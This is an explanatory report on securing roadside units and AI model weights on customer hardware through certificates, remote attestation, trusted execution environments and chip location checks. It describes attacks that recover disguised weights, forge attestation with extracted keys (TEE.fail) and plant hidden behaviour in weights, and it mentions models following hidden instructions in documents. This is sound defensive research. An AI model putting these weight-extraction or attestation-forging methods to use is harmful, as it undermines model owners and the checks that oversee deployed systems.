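After enrolment, the RSU signs requests for the weekly application certificates it uses for broadcasting. The authority may require more than a signature before it issues one. According to the US transport department's training course *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, an agency may have to provide a laboratory report showing that the RSU is secure enough to broadcast signal timing, and proof that the agency owns it. Under a plan to let snowploughs in Minneapolis request green lights, the authority would issue certificates only after a known contact at the depot confirmed receiving the device. A model's owner could likewise ask a trusted person to confirm that the server making the request is the one in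 the hospital.

The authority also has to ensure that each RSU ends up with only one certificate per week, even if the RSU gets no reply and repeats its request, because a unit with two valid certificates could pose as two units.

### A signed broadcast and a two-way session

The draft standard requires the RSU to check data from another device, such as the signal controller, before signing it. The RSU must check that the source is authorised, that nobody has altered the data and, as far as it can, that the data is plausible. If any check fails, the RSU logs the event and doesn't broadcast the data. The signature covers the certificate as well as the message, which stops an attacker from attaching their own certificate to somebody else's signed message.

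When an RSU broadcasts a message, cars can check its signature, but the RSU doesn't authenticate the cars or find out which ones received the message. This suits a junction, where the message is for everyone in range. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study points out that conventional IT security requires the sender and receiver to establish trust beforehand, which isn't practical between an RSU and every car that might pass it.

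The RSU and its traffic centre already have a relationship, so they can use a mutually authenticated session. For most of these connections, AASHTO, ITE and NEMA require version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The two machines exchange fresh random values and temporary public keys, from which both compute the same secret. The server then sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange so far. The client does the same, as the RSU draft requires, and both machines encrypt everything that follows with keys derived from the secret. The signatures cover values that are new each time, so an attacker can't get in by replaying a recorded session.

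During set-up, an administrator tells the RSU which certificates to accept. The rule can cover every name with a given ending, such as a city's domain, so the RSU refuses a neighbouring city's machine even if the same authority certified both cities' machines. For the link to the traffic centre, the RSU must also be able to check the certificate against a stored list. However, anyone who knows a valid password can log in without a certificate. An administrator's password must have at least 14 characters.

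### What a successful check proves

After a successful exchange, the traffic centre knows that the machine at the other end can use a private key that an authority has tied to a particular RSU. Someone who has copied the key, or who can get the RSU's security module to sign for them, would also pass.

Suppose an attacker uses start-up flaws like those in the Kapsch units to run altered software on a genuine RSU. The security module still has the real keys and signs whatever the software sends it, so the unit passes every authentication check even though the checks work as designed. The traffic centre accepts its connection, and the certificate authority issues next week's certificate. The unit can then broadcast a green light for a lane that faces red, and cars will accept the signature.

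USDOT warns that malicious software could use the security module to sign false messages, and suggests that devices install only signed software and use secure boot. With secure boot, the unit checks its software for alterations each time it starts. According to the course, this suits road equipment because the check is entirely local and needs no network. But the traffic centre therefore receives no evidence of the result. If an attacker has defeated secure boot, the RSU can look the same as before from the centre.

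The RSU draft requires the unit to notify the centre when an integrity check on its secure storage fails, but altered software could skip that notification. The laboratory report doesn't help either, because it describes the model of RSU the laboratory tested and can't show what has happened to a particular unit after three years on a pole.

A successful check doesn't show where the RSU is, either, because a stolen RSU can still sign messages after it has been moved. If its certificate limits it to an area, cars can reject messages that claim to come from elsewhere, but an RSU moved two streets away may still be inside that area. An RSU also normally works out its position from satellite signals, which an attacker can fake.

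A server indoors may have no satellite reception, but its owner could time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a correctly signed reply to a fresh question comes back within one millisecond, the chip that signed it is at most 150 kilometres away. This could show that a server hasn't been moved to another continent, but not that it is still in the hospital.

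### Evidence about the software

Attestation provides the missing evidence about what a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334. The attester is a machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to release a key. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

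The verifier also needs an endorsement of the hardware that signs the evidence, typically from the chip's manufacturer, and reference values, typically from the software's suppliers. Reference values are the fingerprints that approved software should produce.

The machine builds its evidence in layers. Code fixed permanently in the chip measures the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, before running it. The boot loader then measures the core of the operating system, which can measure the applications. No program measures itself, because an altered program could report a false measurement. Nothing earlier checks the fixed code, so a flaw there, like the one in the Nvidia chip inside older Tesla computers, could undermine all later measurements.

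Birkholz and colleagues give examples involving both AI models and traffic control. The AI example involves releasing a key, and the possible attackers include the customer. In the traffic example, the equipment accepts commands only from a device or application that has passed attestation. A signal controller could therefore require evidence from the traffic centre's computer, whose software an attacker might also have altered.

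Passing cars couldn't easily do this with every RSU, since they have only seconds and the broadcast is one-way. The credential authority could do it for them by requiring evidence whenever an RSU requests its weekly certificate. The certificate would then also show that the RSU had recently passed the check. But if someone altered the RSU's software the next day, cars could keep trusting that RSU for the rest of the week.

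### Releasing a key to a hospital's server

Suppose a hospital has licensed a model and already stores the encrypted weights on a server with a trusted execution environment (TEE). The model's owner holds the decryption key and acts as both verifier and relying party. The owner could release the key as follows.

1. The server starts, and each layer of software measures the next, ending with the program that will run the model. Inside the TEE, this program generates a new key pair and keeps the private key there.
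2. The server opens a mutually authenticated TLS session with the owner's key service, which sends it a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The server's processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the challenge and the program's new public key.
4. The verifier checks the signature using the chip manufacturer's endorsement, confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with an approved baseline.
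5. The key service checks the owner's other conditions, such as whether the hospital's licence is still valid. It then encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report, which engineers call wrapping the key.
6. The program unwraps the key inside the TEE, decrypts the weights into protected memory and starts answering requests.
7. Before the permission expires, the server goes through the check again with a new challenge. If the measurements no longer match the baseline, the owner doesn't renew it.

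The challenge stops an administrator from recording a good report on Monday, altering the software on Tuesday and sending Monday's report again.

Including the public key in the report prevents an altered server from using an approved server's report to obtain the decryption key. An administrator with both servers could have the altered one pass the challenge to the approved one and send back its genuine report. If the owner sent the decryption key to whichever machine was on the connection, the altered server would receive it. Because the owner wraps the key for the public key in the report, only the TEE that generated that key pair can unwrap it.

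Mutual authentication is still necessary, because the measurements show what a machine is running but not who owns it. Anyone who bought the same kind of server and installed the approved software would get the same measurements, but they would fail at the second step because they wouldn't have the hospital's private key.

The approved baseline matters as much as the exchange. Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation as showing that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the owner has to define "good". Naskar copied weights from a Jetson board as an administrator, and that board would have passed attestation if the baseline had included its set-up. The owner has to approve only configurations in which the hospital's administrator can't read the program's memory and nobody can attach debugging tools.

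The owner also has to update the baseline whenever the software changes. If the hospital installs an urgent security patch before the owner has approved its fingerprint, the server will fail its next renewal. If the owner leaves old versions on the approved list, an attacker can reinstall one with a known flaw. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, a 2026 proposal in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, covers the endorsements and reference values a verifier needs. It says it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge the evidence itself. A small company with one model may therefore have to rely on somebody else's verifier, which would then help determine which machine gets the weights.

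### Checking the model as well as the machine

Microsoft's September 2026 guidance is that the verifier should decide two things before releasing anything sensitive. The first is whether to trust the runtime, meaning the software that will run the model, and the platform beneath it. The second is whether to trust the components the runtime will load, such as the weights, the descriptions of tools the model may use and the indexes of documents it may search. Attestation is the evidence for the first decision, and the second relies on provenance, which is evidence of where a component came from and how it was built.

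A machine can pass the first check and fail the second. Someone could replace the hospital's weights with a version containing hidden behaviour, as researchers did with the models in Android apps, without changing the approved operating system or the program that runs the model. The program could guard against this by checking the owner's signature on the weights before loading them. The hospital has at least as much interest in this check as the owner does, since the altered answers would harm its patients.

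A signature alone doesn't show whether the computer that built the model was secure. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another runtime and evaluates its evidence too, continuing back along the chain until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts. This standard is demanding when several companies have adapted a model in turn, because each would have to provide evidence.

A phone or camera may have to check its model without contacting anyone. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models. The usual TEE on such devices has only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory, while a model with a billion weights takes up about 500 megabytes even at half a byte per weight. The method enlarges the protected memory to 512 megabytes and has the TEE check a sample of the model at a time.

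Before the device ships, its maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer of the model carries a signature, or watermark, that appears only when the layer processes certain secret inputs. While the model generates text, the TEE chooses a few layers at random after every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), copies them into protected memory and runs them on the secret inputs. If a signature is wrong, the device stops the model.

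Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 billion to 15 billion weights. On average, the checks increased the time per token by 9.3% for models stored with four bits per weight and 8.3% for those with eight bits. They increased energy use by about 7%. Running the entire model inside the TEE would have increased the time per token by 473% for the four-bit models and 626% for the eight-bit models.

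Checking only a sample means that an attacker may get away with a change. In one example, the attacker has altered four of a model's 36 layers, and the TEE checks four layers each time. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k layers out of n, the chance that one check misses all the altered layers is

C(32, 4) / C(36, 4) = 35,960 / 58,905 ≈ 0.61

A conversation of 1,000 tokens involves ten checks, and the chance that all ten miss is 0.61^10, or about 0.7%. An attacker who needs to alter only one layer has better odds, because each check would miss the change with probability 32/36, and all ten would miss it about 31% of the time. As a second defence, software beneath the operating system monitors the memory that holds the model for changes.

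Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to stop a reseller from running an unauthorised model on the device, so it protects integrity but doesn't keep the weights secret. The model still runs in ordinary memory, where an administrator might copy it. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy and that the attacker can't manipulate the trusted execution environment (TEE). On a customer's server, such as a hospital's, the customer's administrator controls the operating system, so the method fits a company's own locked cameras much better.

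### What the evidence leaves out

Attestation evidence describes a machine at one moment, often when it started. An attacker who exploits a flaw an hour later may take over a running program without changing any of the recorded measurements. Sending a new challenge every hour won't reveal this if the processor signs the same start-up measurements again. The owner would have to require regular restarts or software that keeps measuring while the model runs. Even then, the attacker may have copied the weights before the next check.

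The report is also trustworthy only if the processor's signing key stays secret. An attacker who extracts that key can forge a report that is indistinguishable from a real one, as the next section discusses.

A processor's report may not cover the accelerator, which is the graphics card or other chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. Microsoft warns that if the path to the accelerator is unprotected, someone who controls the host machine may be able to read or change the decrypted weights. The hospital's server could therefore have a sound TEE in its main processor and still send the weights to a graphics card unprotected.

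Birkholz and colleagues describe how a machine with several parts can report on all of them. In their example, each slot in a large network router produces its own evidence, and a main slot collects this and sends it to the verifier. A server with eight accelerators could do the same, but the owner's rules would have to require eight reports, because a verifier that checks only the reports it receives might not detect that one is missing. The rules would also have to require evidence that the links between the chips are protected.

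Finally, an approved model can still behave harmfully. A roadside camera's model might overlook certain vehicles if someone tampered with its training pictures, even though its owner built it on an approved system and signed it correctly. Even a sound model can follow harmful instructions hidden in a document it reads. Microsoft recommends using a program outside the model to decide which actions to allow, according to fixed rules. This program could, for example, block the hospital's model from sending a patient's records to an outside address. Attestation can show that the program is present and unaltered, but someone still has to write rules that cover the case.

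## Can a security module protect weights as it protects keys?

A security module can protect the key that decrypts a model's weights, but it can rarely protect the weights while the model is running, because they are too large and the processor needs them constantly. A roadside unit (RSU) has a 32-byte signing key. A language model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 gigabytes, 500 million times as much.

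An RSU's signing key can stay in one small chip for its whole life, but a conventional language model uses every weight to produce each token. To produce 20 tokens a second for one user, the processor has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights 20 times, or 320 gigabytes every second. A security module that could do this would be a complete AI computer in a tamper-resistant shell.

Very small models are an exception. A heart monitor's model with 10,000 one-byte weights would take up 10 kilobytes, which might fit in a security chip, although such chips calculate slowly.

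Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes it as often too slow for language models. In practice, designers therefore have to choose where to keep the weights in a form that the machine can use.

### Four designs for phones, cameras and laptops

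A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the obvious place to keep a model's weights, but on a small device it has little memory and can't use the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *TEESlice* that running a whole model inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Some GPUs have their own TEE, but one of these, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, when a fast gaming card without a TEE cost less than $2,000.

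Researchers have therefore tried to protect weights on devices with an ordinary GPU or AI chip. Li and colleagues keep only the private part of the model in the TEE. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguise the weights so that an ordinary GPU can work with them. Naskar, who copied three models from a Jetson board, proposes a chip design called Tessera that decrypts weights only inside the AI processor.

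| Design | Where the weights are while the model runs | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | Private weights in the TEE, a public base model on the GPU | Image models, and language models with a small set of added weights | About a tenth of the computation of comparable protection |
| Amulet | Disguised, on the GPU | 12 models, from the image model AlexNet to the language model GPT-2 XL, on one laptop | 2.8 to 4.8 times the latency of an unprotected GPU, and up to three times the storage |
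| MirageNet | Disguised, on the GPU | Four image models | About 29% fewer images per second than its baseline |
| Tessera | Encrypted in memory, decrypted inside the AI processor | No chip yet, only calculations based on timings from three machines | A projected 1.6% of memory bandwidth |

All four teams assume that the attacker can't break into the TEE or the trusted chip, or learn its secrets by measuring its power draw or emissions. This is reasonable if the attacker controls only the software, but it is a large assumption if the attacker has stolen the camera and can work on the hardware directly.

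### Keeping part of a model in a TEE

Earlier designs put part of a finished model in the TEE and left the rest on the GPU. Some hid the first, middle or last layers, while others hid the largest weights or the steps between layers. Li and colleagues tested one published design of each kind against an attacker who had the public model that the private one was made from.

A company that wants to recognise lorries may download a free image model and train it further on its own photographs. Many attackers could download the same free model and use it to fill in whatever the TEE hides. Li and colleagues also let the attacker query the protected model, with fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. The resulting copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone. With no protection, the figure was 4.57, so even against the best of the five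 designs, the attacker achieved most of the accuracy possible against an unprotected model.

Hiding more of the model would help, but the right amount differed for each model and dataset, and Li and colleagues thought that finding it by trial and error would take too many resources.

Further training changes weights throughout the model, so no small part contains all the private information. TEESlice avoids this problem by splitting the model before that training. The public base stays unchanged on the GPU, so an attacker who copies it gets only weights that were already public. The company trains only the pieces it adds, which run in the TEE. These pieces start out large, and the training procedure shrinks them for as long as the model stays accurate.

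Li and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy overall. When Mao and colleagues tested TEESlice on a standard set of small images, one model's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 93.5%, while another's rose from 82.2% to 84.7%.

TEESlice suits a camera maker that adapts a public model. It does much less for a company that has trained a frontier model from scratch, because that model has no public part to leave outside the secure hardware. Oesch and colleagues similarly conclude from the earlier failures that designers should split a model according to what is secret and what the attacker already knows, instead of hiding whichever layers are easiest to hide.

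### Disguising the weights

The other approach for ordinary GPUs is for the TEE to alter the weights with a secret, send them to the GPU, and correct the GPU's results. Adding a fresh random number to every weight would hide the weights best. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that the TEE would then have to do as much arithmetic to correct the result as it had handed to the GPU. Most designers have instead used changes that need less computation, such as shuffling the columns of a table of weights or multiplying each column by a secret number.

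Disguising weights with changes that take little computation leaves traces of the originals. Multiplying a column that contains 2, 4 and 6 by five gives 10, 20 and 30, but the second number is still twice the first and the third three times the first. If a column in the public base model has nearly the same proportions, an attacker can tell that the disguised column came from it.

Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published disguises are all combinations of four simple operations. They tested five of the seven, on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The attacker needed to control the device and have the public base model and a small amount of data from queries. On average, the attacker's copies were right about 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% when the weights were not disguised and 62.5% when the attacker worked from answers alone.

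One of the five, ArrowCloak, was a replacement for five earlier disguises that its designers had broken in 2025. They backed it with an argument based on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that the argument doesn't hold. They also recovered working models without sending any queries. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. In one test, a stronger version of ArrowCloak cut this agreement to 48% but required more work from the TEE.

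Saini and colleagues exploited a different shortcut. To save time, some designs have the TEE prepare a small set of secret masks when it starts, then mix those same masks again for every request. Reusing secrets like this is a well-known mistake in cryptography. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes without needing a public base model, even though they assumed that the TEE itself was perfect. A Llama model of that size has 32 layers, so at the same rate the whole model would take a little over three hours.

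Even a weak disguise can be slow, because most of these designs send data into the TEE and out again at every layer. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype with their own disguise, which held up against their attack, although they didn't adapt the attack to it. The prototype took about 0.9 seconds to run one block of a small language model. The GPU's arithmetic took about 5 milliseconds of that, and the rest was spent disguising, moving and restoring data. A better-engineered version would be faster, but moving data in and out of the TEE is hard to avoid.

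Amulet needs only two exchanges with the TEE per request, one at the start and one at the end. Write X for a layer's input, W for its weights, and P, Q₀ and Q₁ for secret tables of random numbers. The GPU receives only the two disguised products in brackets:

(P X Q₀)(Q₀⁻¹ W Q₁) = P (X W) Q₁

Q₀⁻¹ undoes Q₀, leaving the correct result, XW, disguised by a new secret table, Q₁. The next layer's weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, which undoes Q₁, and the process repeats through the model until the TEE removes the last disguise. The secret tables mix all the rows and columns together, which hides far more than shuffling or scaling them.

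The steps between layers are harder. A step such as setting negative numbers to zero doesn't work on mixed-up numbers, so the GPU has to change how the numbers are disguised before and after it. Much of Amulet's overhead comes from this. The image model ResNet-50, for example, grows from 90 to 266 megabytes. Amulet is still eight to nine times faster than running the whole model in the TEE, and it doesn't change the models' answers.

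The TEE also needs fresh masks for every request. Preparing them takes about 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model, and the laptop can do this while idle. Mao and colleagues tested their language models on judging whether a film review was favourable, which takes one pass through the model, but generating text takes one pass per token. If each pass needed its own masks, a 100-token reply would need more than a minute of preparation.

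Mao and colleagues offer a proof that Amulet's disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested Amulet, so its proof still needs the kind of outside scrutiny that exposed the gaps in ArrowCloak's proof.

The evidence for MirageNet is weaker. Its method, ConvShatter, splits each small image filter into several pieces, mixes in decoys and shuffles the order. Zheng and colleagues report that attackers' copies were only 0.56 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone. But an attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and work from the answers, so no disguise can push this figure below one. The low result suggests that the attack they tested was a poor choice. The published speeds cover only AlexNet, a simple model from 2012, and the paper's summary contains a placeholder instead of a figure for its speed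 advantage.

### Decrypting inside the AI processor

Naskar's Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in the device's memory, so they would not need to be disguised. An administrator who reads the shared memory gets nothing useful. A small circuit between the memory and the AI processor decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time, and the readable weights exist only briefly, inside the processor.

Decryption normally has to wait for the data, but Tessera's circuit can start earlier. It uses the key and the memory address to compute a stream of random-looking bits. The address is available before the data arrives, so the circuit can compute the stream while the data is being fetched, then combine the stream with the data almost instantly. On a Jetson AGX Orin board, Naskar measured about 12 nanoseconds to compute the bits for one 64-byte piece and about 39 nanoseconds to fetch the piece from memory.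 The circuit would take up less than 0.02% of that board's chip.

Some existing memory encryption works on blocks of 4,096 bytes. If the AI processor needs only 128 bytes, the device still has to fetch and decrypt the whole block, which is 32 times as much data. Image models for small devices often read their weights in pieces this small.

Nobody has built the chip, and Naskar describes the projected speeds as upper limits. At the projected 22.1 gigabytes a second, the 16-gigabyte model from the start of this section would produce a token about every 0.7 seconds. Tessera therefore suits smaller models better.

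The design also doesn't protect integrity yet. An attacker who can write to the memory can flip bits in the encrypted weights, which flips the same bits in the decrypted weights, and the design won't detect the change. In a camera, this could make the model overlook certain vehicles. Naskar calls the lack of integrity protection the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design in a product.

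Naskar also leaves out attacks that disturb the chip's power supply, like the one researchers reported using on Tesla's newer driving computer. Oesch and colleagues cite designs that defend against emissions measurement by splitting every sensitive number into random shares. For these designs, chip area multiplied by delay is about five times that of unprotected ones.

### Servers with encrypted memory

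Servers can protect a whole model without splitting or disguising it. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a confidential virtual machine, which is an entire operating system with its programs inside a TEE. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX technology protects one program at a time.

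Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a matching mode since the H100. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other, and each provides its own attestation. The model's owner can check both before releasing the decryption key.

Memory size is no longer the obstacle. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel raised the memory SGX can protect from 512 megabytes on its older PC chips to a terabyte on servers, enough to hold the 16-gigabyte model about 60 times over. The main limit is availability. Liu and colleagues note that GPUs with a mature TEE are still mostly recent Nvidia server models.

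The same hardware can also protect a customer from the model's owner. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service in which the Canadian AI company Cohere uses confidential computing to keep customers' data private from both Cohere and cloud providers. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the model, so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't leak or record the data. A hospital might want the same assurance about a licensed model on its own server, because it can't see what the owner's program does inside the TEE.

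### Frontier models on customers' premises

Some of the most valuable models are now moving onto such servers. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres, on Nvidia hardware with confidential computing. Anthropic and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) are also bringing frontier AI to customers' premises (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). Saini and colleagues attribute the demand to companies' worries about exposing trade secrets to competitors and about the legal risk of sending confidential data to a model provider.

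One published design for this situation is the Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE. The manifest accompanies the model and sets the conditions under which a machine may receive the weights. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026), the customer runs the infrastructure and keeps its records there, while the provider's weights work only in an approved program. The release works much like the one described earlier for the hospital's server, with checks on the program's measurements and an authorisation that must be kept up to date.

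A common format could spare each company from inventing its own rules, and would let customers read the conditions before buying. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration can show that the rules give the right decision when the evidence is accurate, but that accuracy depends on the hardware.

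### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, an attack on that hardware. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that the processor's attestation relies on from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could use this key to sign a false report for any machine. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report obtaining AMD's attestation keys.

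They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Applications, including a front end for a language model, then accepted a machine that was running its work without TEE protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' explanation that Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its "trust anchor", so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

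With such a key, the administrator of the hospital's server could send the model's owner a report that the approved program was running in a TEE when it was really running on an ordinary machine. Mutual authentication wouldn't prevent this, because the administrator is entitled to use the hospital's server and its identity. The owner would release the decryption key, and the administrator could copy the weights. The key used to forge the report could also come from a different server, such as a spare.

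There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a model this way. The other targets Chuang and colleagues describe were blockchain services. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research.

The weakness is partly a side effect of protecting more memory. The older PC version of SGX encrypted the same data differently each time. The newer server versions always encrypt the same data in the same place the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They also dropped the checks that detected altered or replayed data.

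Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public shortly before. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), they worked against SGX on third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to DDR5, the current type, and Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. A customer who bought newer servers to escape the earlier attacks would therefore have gained little.

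### What the chipmakers promise

Intel responded that TEE.fail didn't change its earlier statement that the product isn't meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning countermeasures. AMD has a feature that hides encrypted data from malicious software on the host, but The Hacker News notes that it was on during the researchers' test and didn't stop them. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a fix, and a fix for the GPU alone would still let attackers forge the processor's attestation.

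Intel told the researchers that it can't change how its existing chips encrypt memory, so an update can't fix the problem. Programmers can write software that leaks less information, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive. No later fix for the affected chips appears to be public, so the weakness may last as long as the servers do.

Leaving physical attacks out of scope makes sense in a guarded data centre. A cloud customer mainly worries about other customers' software, hackers and administrators who work remotely, and encrypted memory helps against all of them. A TEE.fail attacker would have to enter the building, reach the right server and work on it without being seen by a colleague or caught on camera. The cloud company has strong reasons to prevent this, because one incident could drive away many customers.

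When a server is kept in a customer's back room, the person with the key to the door may be the attacker. The hospital's administrator can take the server out of its rack on a Sunday, record the work as maintenance and put the server back before Monday. A lid switch might log the opening, but the administrator may also control the log. Chuang and colleagues describe the same problem with server TEEs, which rely on the operator for physical security even though many people use them so that they don't have to trust the operator.

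Buyers can easily miss this, because people often credit TEEs with more protection than the chipmakers claim. Li and colleagues, for example, say a TEE can stop maintenance staff with physical access, but they did not test physical attacks. Oesch and colleagues want every claim about a TEE to state which physical attacks its makers tested, which they defended against and which they excluded. For a model on a customer's premises, the excluded attacks may be the most important of these.

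### What a model's owner can still do

Some users of TEEs have responded to TEE.fail by checking where the hardware is and sending secrets only to machines in a known cloud data centre. This helps a company that rents servers, but not the owner of a model on a hospital's server, because that server is supposed to be in the hospital.

A stricter method is to approve individual processors. The owner records the identity of the processor in each server before delivery and refuses evidence from any other. A key extracted from a spare server would then be useless. An administrator with enough time could still attack the approved server itself, but this would interrupt the hospital's service and risk damaging a machine whose loss people would notice.

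The owner could also make the back room more like a data centre by supplying the server in a sealed enclosure with tamper sensors, keeping it in a locked cage that only the owner's staff can open, and requiring two people to be present for repairs. Each measure adds to the price and makes the hospital more dependent on the owner. For a specialised model of modest value, approved processors and a good contract may be enough. A company with a frontier model has more to lose if a single copy is stolen, and may prefer to let customers host only a smaller model on their premises.

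A security module is still useful in such a server. If it holds the server's identity key, the key never leaves the module, so a stranger in another building can't use a forged attestation report to pose as the hospital. But the hospital's own administrator can still use the module where it is.

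## What happens when a unit is taken away or cut off from its operator?

When a roadside unit (RSU) goes silent, the traffic centre can't tell a theft from a power failure, a cut cable or a jammed radio link. The operator has to decide how long others should keep trusting a silent unit, and the manufacturer has to decide how long the unit should keep working alone. If the unit reconnects, its position may help explain why it went silent.

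### Locating an RSU

NTCIP 1218, the American protocol for managing RSUs, lets a traffic centre set a reference position for each unit and receive a warning when the unit's satellite reading is too far from it. Readings vary by several metres even when the unit is still, so a centre might set the limit at 50 metres. The warning would reveal an RSU that a thief had plugged in at home, but only if the thief connected it to the centre and did not alter its software. Altered software can keep reporting the old position, and a thief who wants the parts will not switch the unit on.

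A regional certificate is harder to get round because the passing car does the check. The IEEE 1609.2 standard, which defines these certificates, lets the authority restrict one to a circle, a rectangle, a polygon or a named country. An attacker can write a false position into a message, but the car can estimate where the sender is from its own position, because the safety radio seldom reaches much more than a kilometre. A car in Tucson can therefore reject a message from an RSU certified only for a junction in Phoenix, more than 150 kilometres away, whatever position the message gives. To get past the check, the attacker would also have to feed false signals to the car's satellite receiver.

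Certifying an RSU for a small region restricts a thief more but makes maintenance harder. If Maricopa County certified each of its 750 RSUs only for the 300 metres around its own junction, a stolen one would be useless at almost all the other junctions. But a technician couldn't swap in a spare until it had a certificate for that junction. A county-wide certificate would avoid that delay but let a thief use the unit at any of the 750 junctions.

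### Locating an AI chip

The regional check works because the car is nearby and its driver has no reason to help the thief. The people near a customer-owned server may be the ones its owner distrusts, so the owner or the chip's maker has to locate it remotely. Most of this work so far has aimed to enforce American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers use the software to monitor their chips' performance across data centres, and it could also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. The software is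 free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from network delay and server telemetry (the readings a machine sends about itself), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The customer's administrator controls much of what a server reports, and can route its traffic through another country so that its network address points to the wrong place. A cloud provider that wants more chips has good reason to install the software and not tamper with it. A smuggler would never install it, so the useful sign is missing reports. If Nvidia sold a thousand chips to a company in Malaysia and none ever appeared in the system,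 someone should visit the company to look for them.

Delay is harder to fake, because a signed reply can't travel faster than light. Suppose a time server in Singapore sends a chip a fresh question and gets a correctly signed reply after 2 milliseconds. The chip can't be in China, because the nearest part is about 2,000 kilometres away and a round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip may be in China or on a congested network in Singapore.

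The method is also accurate only to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, it can't distinguish a server in Singapore from one in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. To place a server within 100 metres, the owner would need to time the reply to within a microsecond, but the time a chip takes to compute a signature varies by more than that.

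The inference fails if anything other than the chip can sign the reply. An attacker who had extracted the signing key could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip was running elsewhere. Without the key, forwarding the question to the real chip wouldn't help the attacker, because the detour would delay the reply.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check of this kind for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Eight members of the House, from both parties, introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

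The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The options include location signals from the chip, inspections of the customer's site, and written assurances from companies. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A company that knows the date of an audit can move chips before an inspector arrives to count them and compare serial numbers.

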